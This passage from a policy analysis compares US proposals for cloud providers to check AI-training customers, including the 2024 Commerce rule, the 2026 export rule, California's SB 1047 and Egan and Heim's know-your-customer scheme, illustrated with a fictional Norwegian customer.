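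The rule's ownership test is better than the one in the 2024 proposal because it depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A listed Chinese company could not avoid the rule just because no individual owned 25 per cent of it. Fjordtale would not be affected, since Norway is not under an arms embargo.

The rule also requires less information about what the customer is doing. A data centre knows how many chips it rents out and can investigate who owns the customer. But the customer's activity still matters for one exception, which covers commercial recommender systems that choose what to show people in online shops or on social media. To rely on it, somebody has to know that a customer with 5,000 chips is using them for recommendations and not to train a language model, and cloud providers said in 2024 that they could not tell.

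The exporter also needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips. Data centres that already supply computing above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau is taking comments until 19 January, so some of this may change.

#### The gap in Virginia

The new rule concerns chips that leave the United States. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) likewise describes it as a control on certain foreign data centre activities. No chip leaves the country when a Chinese company logs in to a server in Virginia. Oddly, Commerce now restricts the rental in Singapore, which the 2024 proposal would have missed, but not the one in Virginia, which the proposal was meant to make providers report. Other rules may still prevent the Virginia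 rental if the company is on a sanctions list or works on military intelligence.

The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by letting Commerce control remote use of chips as well as shipments. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The November rule works by controlling shipments to data centres, which suggests that Commerce still lacks the power the bill would give it. The bill would let Commerce require licences, and probably reports as a condition of them, but it would not itself restore the duty in section 7.308.

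CSET earlier advised Commerce, with reasonable arguments, not to restrict American cloud companies' sales to Chinese customers. It thought that few Chinese organisations were seeking controlled chips through American providers, and that a ban would push them towards foreign suppliers, leaving the government without its view of Chinese AI development. The number of such customers may well have grown since, as the gap in chips has widened, but the point about visibility still holds. Under a reporting duty, the customer can stay on American machines, where officials can learn about the training run, whereas a customer refused a licence will probably train elsewhere.

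CSET also warned that any such control would depend heavily on how well providers check their customers. The identity checks that Commerce has left unfinished since 2021 are still needed, even with a purpose-built export rule.

### State laws on developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish information about those models and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Neither law requires cloud providers to report or check their customers. California's earlier SB 1047 would have required this, but the governor vetoed it.

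Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Illinois's SB 315 does too, and the state legislature had just passed it when Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) compared the three in June. In the European Union, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and adds duties on testing, incidents and cybersecurity for such models.

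The states have thus kept Biden's threshold for training compute, which can miss capable models trained with less. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, probably took far less compute to train despite its hacking ability. Biden left open whether later fine-tuning counts towards the total, and California decided that it does.

In other respects these laws fit their purpose better than the cloud duty did. They apply to American developers as well as foreign ones, and they require reports from the company that has the information. Fjordtale would have to describe its own model and report its incidents if it did enough business in California for the law to apply. The Stored Communications Act would not prevent this, because nobody would be disclosing a customer's records. But California has no practical way to question a developer in Shenzhen that sells nothing in the state, and it learns about most models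 only when the developer releases them, whereas a cloud provider's report would have arrived before training began.

### The federal measures of 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on frontier AI and cybersecurity that takes almost the opposite approach to the interim test of 2023. It requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cyber defence agency, to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. Models qualify as "covered frontier models" based on the results rather than a fixed number of operations.

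Developers of these models can then choose to give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump had declined to sign an earlier draft less than two weeks before, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The only substantive difference was that the draft allowed 90 days.

This avoids the threshold mismatch, because the test measures hacking ability directly. It also avoids the knowledge mismatch, because government testers can examine the model itself. Secrecy is a drawback, since a developer may have to ask officials whether its model qualifies. Latham & Watkins doubted that the definition would cover many more models than the existing 10²⁶ thresholds do, given the administration's dislike of heavy regulation.

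The larger weakness is that participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out any licensing or clearance requirement. A foreign company whose government wanted its model for hacking would be unlikely to volunteer. Officials could download and test an open-weight model themselves, but they would need another way to find out about a private one. The target mismatch is therefore reversed, since the developers most likely to come forward are those the government can already question. Davis Wright Tremaine suspected that officials might use the review to pressure developers, which could make the scheme less voluntary in practice, though again mainly for companies within the government's reach.

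The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the same limits. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the accord is a set of voluntary commitments on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Auditors inside a company can see far more than a cloud provider, and the commitments do not depend on a computing threshold. But they cover a company's own controls rather than its customers' training, and Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, are not among the six.

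Three proposals in Congress would go further. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none had become law by 4 December:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would provide for evaluations without setting binding federal safety standards.
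- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm that their models cause to others.

All three proposals rely mainly on testing models and regulating their developers, so they would avoid requiring cloud providers to report facts the providers lack. How well they would avoid the threshold mismatch depends on how each defines an advanced model. The power to block a model, which the 2024 proposal would not have given Commerce, would be hardest to use against a foreign developer with no American office. In that case, the cloud provider may still be the only company an American regulator can question, but the main duties in these proposals do not fall on cloud providers.

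## How would a customer check designed for AI training differ?

A check designed for AI training would start from the amount of computing power a customer wants to buy, which the provider knows before signing a contract. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed such a scheme to the US government in October 2023, the month Biden signed his order. California's legislature passed a simpler version in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

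### Egan and Heim's scheme

Cloud providers would run full checks only on customers whose total computation reached a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting with the amount developers had used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of Biden's interim threshold. Egan and Heim accepted that some smaller models could already help attackers, but thought checking every AI customer would produce too much information to be useful.

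Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. They might lower it as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation, or raise it if society became better at coping with such models. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) later suggested in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that regulators could adjust the threshold when a new model matched earlier ones on a broad set of tests with less computation. The threshold could then fall very steeply, given how little computation DeepSeek-V3.2 needed to come close to Grok 4.

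#### Before the sale

Egan and Heim would have providers check customers during the sales negotiations that large orders usually require. The provider would identify the company and its directors, senior managers and beneficial owners, compare their details with government registries, and ask in general terms what the computing power was for. It would also collect the owners' government identification numbers, which Commerce left out of its 2024 proposal. Asking for these numbers is easier to justify for a few customers spending tens of millions of dollars than for everyone who rents a server.

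For customers who buy computing power a little at a time, the provider would add up chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut off access. Egan and Heim expected few customers to end up near the threshold, because most use either far less computation or far more.

The provider would not have to establish that a customer was training a model, so a company that used the same number of chip-hours to run a chatbot would probably go through the same check. Some developers would also reach the threshold while training a smaller model than it is meant to catch, since Egan and Heim note that experiments can bring total use to two to four times what the training itself needs. These mistakes would mean some extra paperwork for the customer, whereas a similar mistake under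 the 2024 proposal would send the customer's details to the Commerce Department.

#### After the check

The provider would keep records on every customer above the threshold but report only those that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Signs of high risk could include appearing on a sanctions list or the Entity List, unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for much more computing power than developers of leading models normally use. Nationality would still matter, but the provider would also check American companies and report any whose funding it could not trace.

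Officials could order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the scheme's rules. Egan and Heim also wanted Commerce to require a licence before a provider supplied computing above the threshold to an organisation on the Entity List. They opposed a ban on all Chinese customers, partly because a provider can cut off access to rented chips, which is not possible once chips have been exported.

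Egan and Heim hoped the scheme would show officials which companies were doing the most advanced work, but the reporting duty covers only high-risk customers. To learn about the others, officials would have to inspect providers' records or ask for totals.

A new unit in the Commerce Department would write and enforce the rules, working with providers and with FinCEN, the Treasury agency that enforces similar rules for banks. Egan and Heim worried that the unit would depend too much on the companies' expertise, and recommended bringing in outside researchers. They also wanted substantial penalties, because US banks largely ignored their reporting duties until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Banks then filed many more reports, and customers became more evasive.

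The United States would start with diplomacy abroad and threaten to withhold chips only if needed. In the longer term, Egan and Heim wanted a counterpart to the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

### California's duty on cluster operators

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) mainly concerned AI developers, but section 22604 would have applied to anyone operating a large computing cluster. Its definition of a cluster came from Biden's interim test and had the same loophole for long training runs on slower clusters.

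The duty applied when a customer used computing resources "sufficient to train a covered model". Until 2027, that meant a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million. Section 22604 did not say which of these figures an operator should use. But the word "sufficient" made the test depend on what the hardware could do, so an operator could start a check without seeing the customer's code.

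American and foreign customers would have faced the same check. The operator would have asked who they were and why they needed the cluster, then assessed whether they intended to train a covered model. It would have repeated the check each time a customer used that much computing power.

The bill's requirements to record payment details, down to virtual currency wallets, and the IP address and time of every login closely follow those in Trump's 2021 order. Such records add little when a company openly spends $100 million. Section 22604 did not require operators to identify beneficial owners, who would matter more if the customer were a front company. Operators would have to keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request.

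The bill's boldest requirement was that operators be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". Commerce had proposed nothing like this. The requirement covered operating models as well as training them, so a shutdown could take a customer's finished product offline. An earlier version tied the shutdown ability to an emergency, but the final section did not say when an operator had to use it.

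Operators could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. Under the 2024 proposal, Prairie Cloud, the fictional provider, risked a penalty of up to $240 million over one contract.

#### Objections

The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition of business groups, called the customer checks "extremely intrusive". It objected that operators would have to collect personal data and predict what customers intended to do, and warned that customers would leave American cloud providers. Its letter quoted an old version of the bill, under which operators had to assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had proposed changing "deploy" to "train", and the final bill used "train". It also let operators accept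 a company's contact details in place of an individual's, which partly answers the objection about personal data.

Civil liberties groups were more concerned about government power. In March 2024, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2024) said it was unclear when officials could demand customer records or a shutdown, and feared they could gain control over models with lawful uses. The final version still did not settle this, though the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction. Requesting customer records without a subpoena might also have conflicted with the federal Stored Communications Act.

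Another objection, made in R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, was that the $100 million test relied on "average market prices of cloud compute", which are hard to determine because large customers negotiate their own prices and discounts. An operator could not use its own invoice for the test, since a customer with a good discount might pay $90 million for computing that cost others $110 million.

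Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He did not specifically criticise the duty on operators in his veto message, but his argument also applies to that duty, which used the same thresholds.

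### One contract under two schemes

As before, the fictional Norwegian translation company Fjordtale signs a $120 million contract with Prairie on 3 March for 60,000 chips over forty days. This example compares the 2024 proposal, assumed to be in force with Biden's interim test, and Egan and Heim's scheme at a threshold of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

| | 2024 proposed rule | Egan and Heim's scheme |
|---|---|---|
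| Before signing | Prairie verifies Fjordtale's identity when it opens an account in February | Prairie sees the size of the order and checks Fjordtale's owners, directors, funding and purpose |
| What triggers the AI duty | Knowledge that the deal could result in a reportable model, here from Fjordtale's specifications | The number of chip-hours in the contract |
| On 3 March | Prairie signs and has 15 days to report | Prairie signs if Fjordtale has passed the checks |
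| What Commerce receives | A report on Fjordtale and its training run | A report only if Fjordtale matches the high-risk profile |
| During training | Prairie answers Commerce's questions and corrects errors | Prairie checks whether Fjordtale's use fits its stated purpose |
| Power to stop service | Special measures, after a finding about malicious cyber activity | An order to pause or end service if Fjordtale breaks the scheme's rules |

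Prairie can decide whether Egan and Heim's scheme applies without reading Fjordtale's specifications. The chips could perform at most 4.1 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly twenty times the threshold. Fjordtale could stay below the threshold only if its chips averaged about 5 per cent of their top speed or less, and a customer paying $120 million is very unlikely to use them so little.

Whether Prairie has to report Fjordtale depends partly on the year. Fjordtale has a known founder and an ordinary business, but it plans to use five times as much computation as GPT-4 needed. In March 2024 this might have counted as an unusually large request. It would seem much less unusual now, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about five times as much as Fjordtale plans to. Prairie would then keep its records without reporting Fjordtale, and Commerce might never hear about the model. The 2024 proposal would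 give officials more information about lawful developers like Fjordtale, though Egan and Heim's scheme would examine them more thoroughly before they got the chips.

Suppose instead that Fjordtale rents the chips on demand, without a contract. At its planned rate of training, it would reach 50 per cent of the threshold on the fourth day and the full threshold on the eighth. Prairie would probably have to cut Fjordtale off before finishing the checks. The warnings suit customers whose computing use grows slowly, but a provider has to check a customer this large before the sale.

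The 2024 proposal would not normally require Prairie to report a Texas company that placed the same order. Egan and Heim's scheme would require Prairie to check the company as it checked Fjordtale. A national weather service would probably have to explain its purpose too, but Prairie would have no reason to report it.

### Which faults come from the hacking rules?

Several faults in the 2024 proposal came from attaching AI training to a cyber emergency, and a new law could avoid them. It could cover customers of every nationality and be triggered by the size of the order, so providers would not have to guess whether a model might help hackers. It could also set its own test for stopping service. Egan and Heim thought an executive order could provide the authority, but the emergency powers act (IEEPA) covers only dealings with a foreign interest. Checks on American customers would therefore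 probably need a statute, which could also resolve the conflict with the Stored Communications Act.

Commerce also inherited the practice of asking the cloud provider for all the information. That made sense when the customer was a hacker who would not answer questions, but a lawful developer can describe its own training run. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign digital statements listing the data, code, software environment, main settings and type of chip used to train a model, and when training started and ended. Each statement would include a digital fingerprint of the finished model, so anyone with a copy could check that the statement refers to that exact file.

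The signature does not prove the statement is true, and a fingerprint of the finished model can exist only after training. The proposal's list of training claims also omits the number of operations. Still, a regulator could require a similar signed statement before training and have the provider check the parts it can see. If Fjordtale declared a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, Prairie could confirm the type and number of chips and the dates. It could also confirm that the true figure was no more than the chips could perform, but Fjordtale could still understate its run considerably.

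On the provider's side, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's total operations from billing and usage records and send the totals twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited auditors. Providers have these records, and the totals could show whether a restricted customer had exceeded a limit. But Fjordtale could begin and finish its forty-day run between two reports, so a regulator that wanted early warning would still need a check at the time of sale.

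### Which faults would remain?

A customer check by cloud providers cannot cover developers that use their own chips. Egan and Heim suggested extending their scheme to these developers, though doing so would probably require additional legal authority. The developers would then be checking themselves, so officials would need another way to verify their reports.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how chips could produce receipts for the work they do. A developer could use the receipts to show that none of its jobs contributed to a training run above the threshold. It would also have to show that the operations in the receipts added up to its data centres' full capacity, since otherwise it could leave out the jobs it wanted to hide. The method protects the developer's secrets better than an inspection of its code, but it needs chips that can produce trustworthy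 receipts and a full count of the developer's data centres.

#### Providers abroad

Foreign cloud companies would stay outside the scheme unless their own governments joined it, and Egan and Heim thought American action alone could push some customers towards countries with looser rules. They cited an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had enough power for a large training run, a wide range that suggests the available information was incomplete. American technology companies owned most of these data centres, which gives Washington some leverage.

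*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats Biden's order as a working precedent for customer checks, although no provider ever had to carry them out. It warns that a customer refused by one provider could spread its work across several, or across countries. Within the United States, providers could compare customer lists, and Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, which finds the names two lists share without revealing the rest. They wanted the government to publish guidance first, because antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors.

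Countries that do not trust each other would need evidence that does not depend on a provider's word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that data centres keep a register of their jobs. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that it took place. Another option is to group chips into small pods with outside connections too slow for the pods to train one large model together. Both methods require far more cooperation than a customer check, and a government that wanted to train a hacking model in secret would have a strong reason to refuse.

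#### Dangerous models that need little computation

A check triggered by large orders will miss a customer who places a small one to fine-tune an existing model. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047 cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour with 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one token for every 65 million used in the original training.

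To cover jobs that small, a provider would have to check nearly all its AI customers. Even then, it could not tell from a customer's identity whether the training examples taught a model to write better emails or to break into computers. Egan and Heim left these risks to other safeguards, such as intelligence work on known threats and cooperation between government and industry against malicious cyber activity.
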